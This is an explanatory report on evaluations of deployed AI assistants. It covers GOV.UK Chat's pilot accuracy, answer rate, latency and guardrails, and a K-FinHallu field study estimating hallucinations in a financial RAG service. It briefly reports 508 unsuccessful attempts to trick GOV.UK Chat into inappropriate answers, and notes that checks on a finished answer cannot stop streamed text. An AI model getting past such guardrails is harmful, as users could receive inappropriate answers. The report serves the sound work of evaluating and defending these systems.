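The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results of two public pilots. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, the assistant answered 88% of questions within its scope, and an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. If the accuracy and answer rates apply to the same questions, the assistant accurately answered about 79% of questions within its scope. Reviewers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers in the first pilot, and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the second.

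The pilots also recorded 508 attempts to trick the assistant into giving an inappropriate answer, none of them successful. If those attempts were a random sample of future ones, this result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of attempts succeed. The count leaves out any success nobody noticed.

The service became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026. In the following weeks it handled more than 15,000 questions and performed as well as in the latest pilot, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

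The pilot report describes how the guardrails affect delay, but it doesn't give the cost per answer, divide the unanswered 12% by cause, or compare results with individual guardrails on and off. Users were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers, and they liked seeing the first part of an answer before the rest was ready. But showing text early would require redesigning some of the guardrails, since a check on the finished answer can't stop words the user has already read.

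*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports a field test of a deployed financial RAG service. People assessed 2,265 answers and flagged 960 for errors, broadly defined to include outdated source documents. Closer inspection of 434 flagged answers found 224 hallucinations. Applying that share to all 960 gives about 495 hallucinations, or 21.9% of the answers assessed. A team with few expert reviewers could use the same two-stage method. It should also inspect some of the answers that passed the first stage, because the estimate assumes that none of them contained a hallucination.
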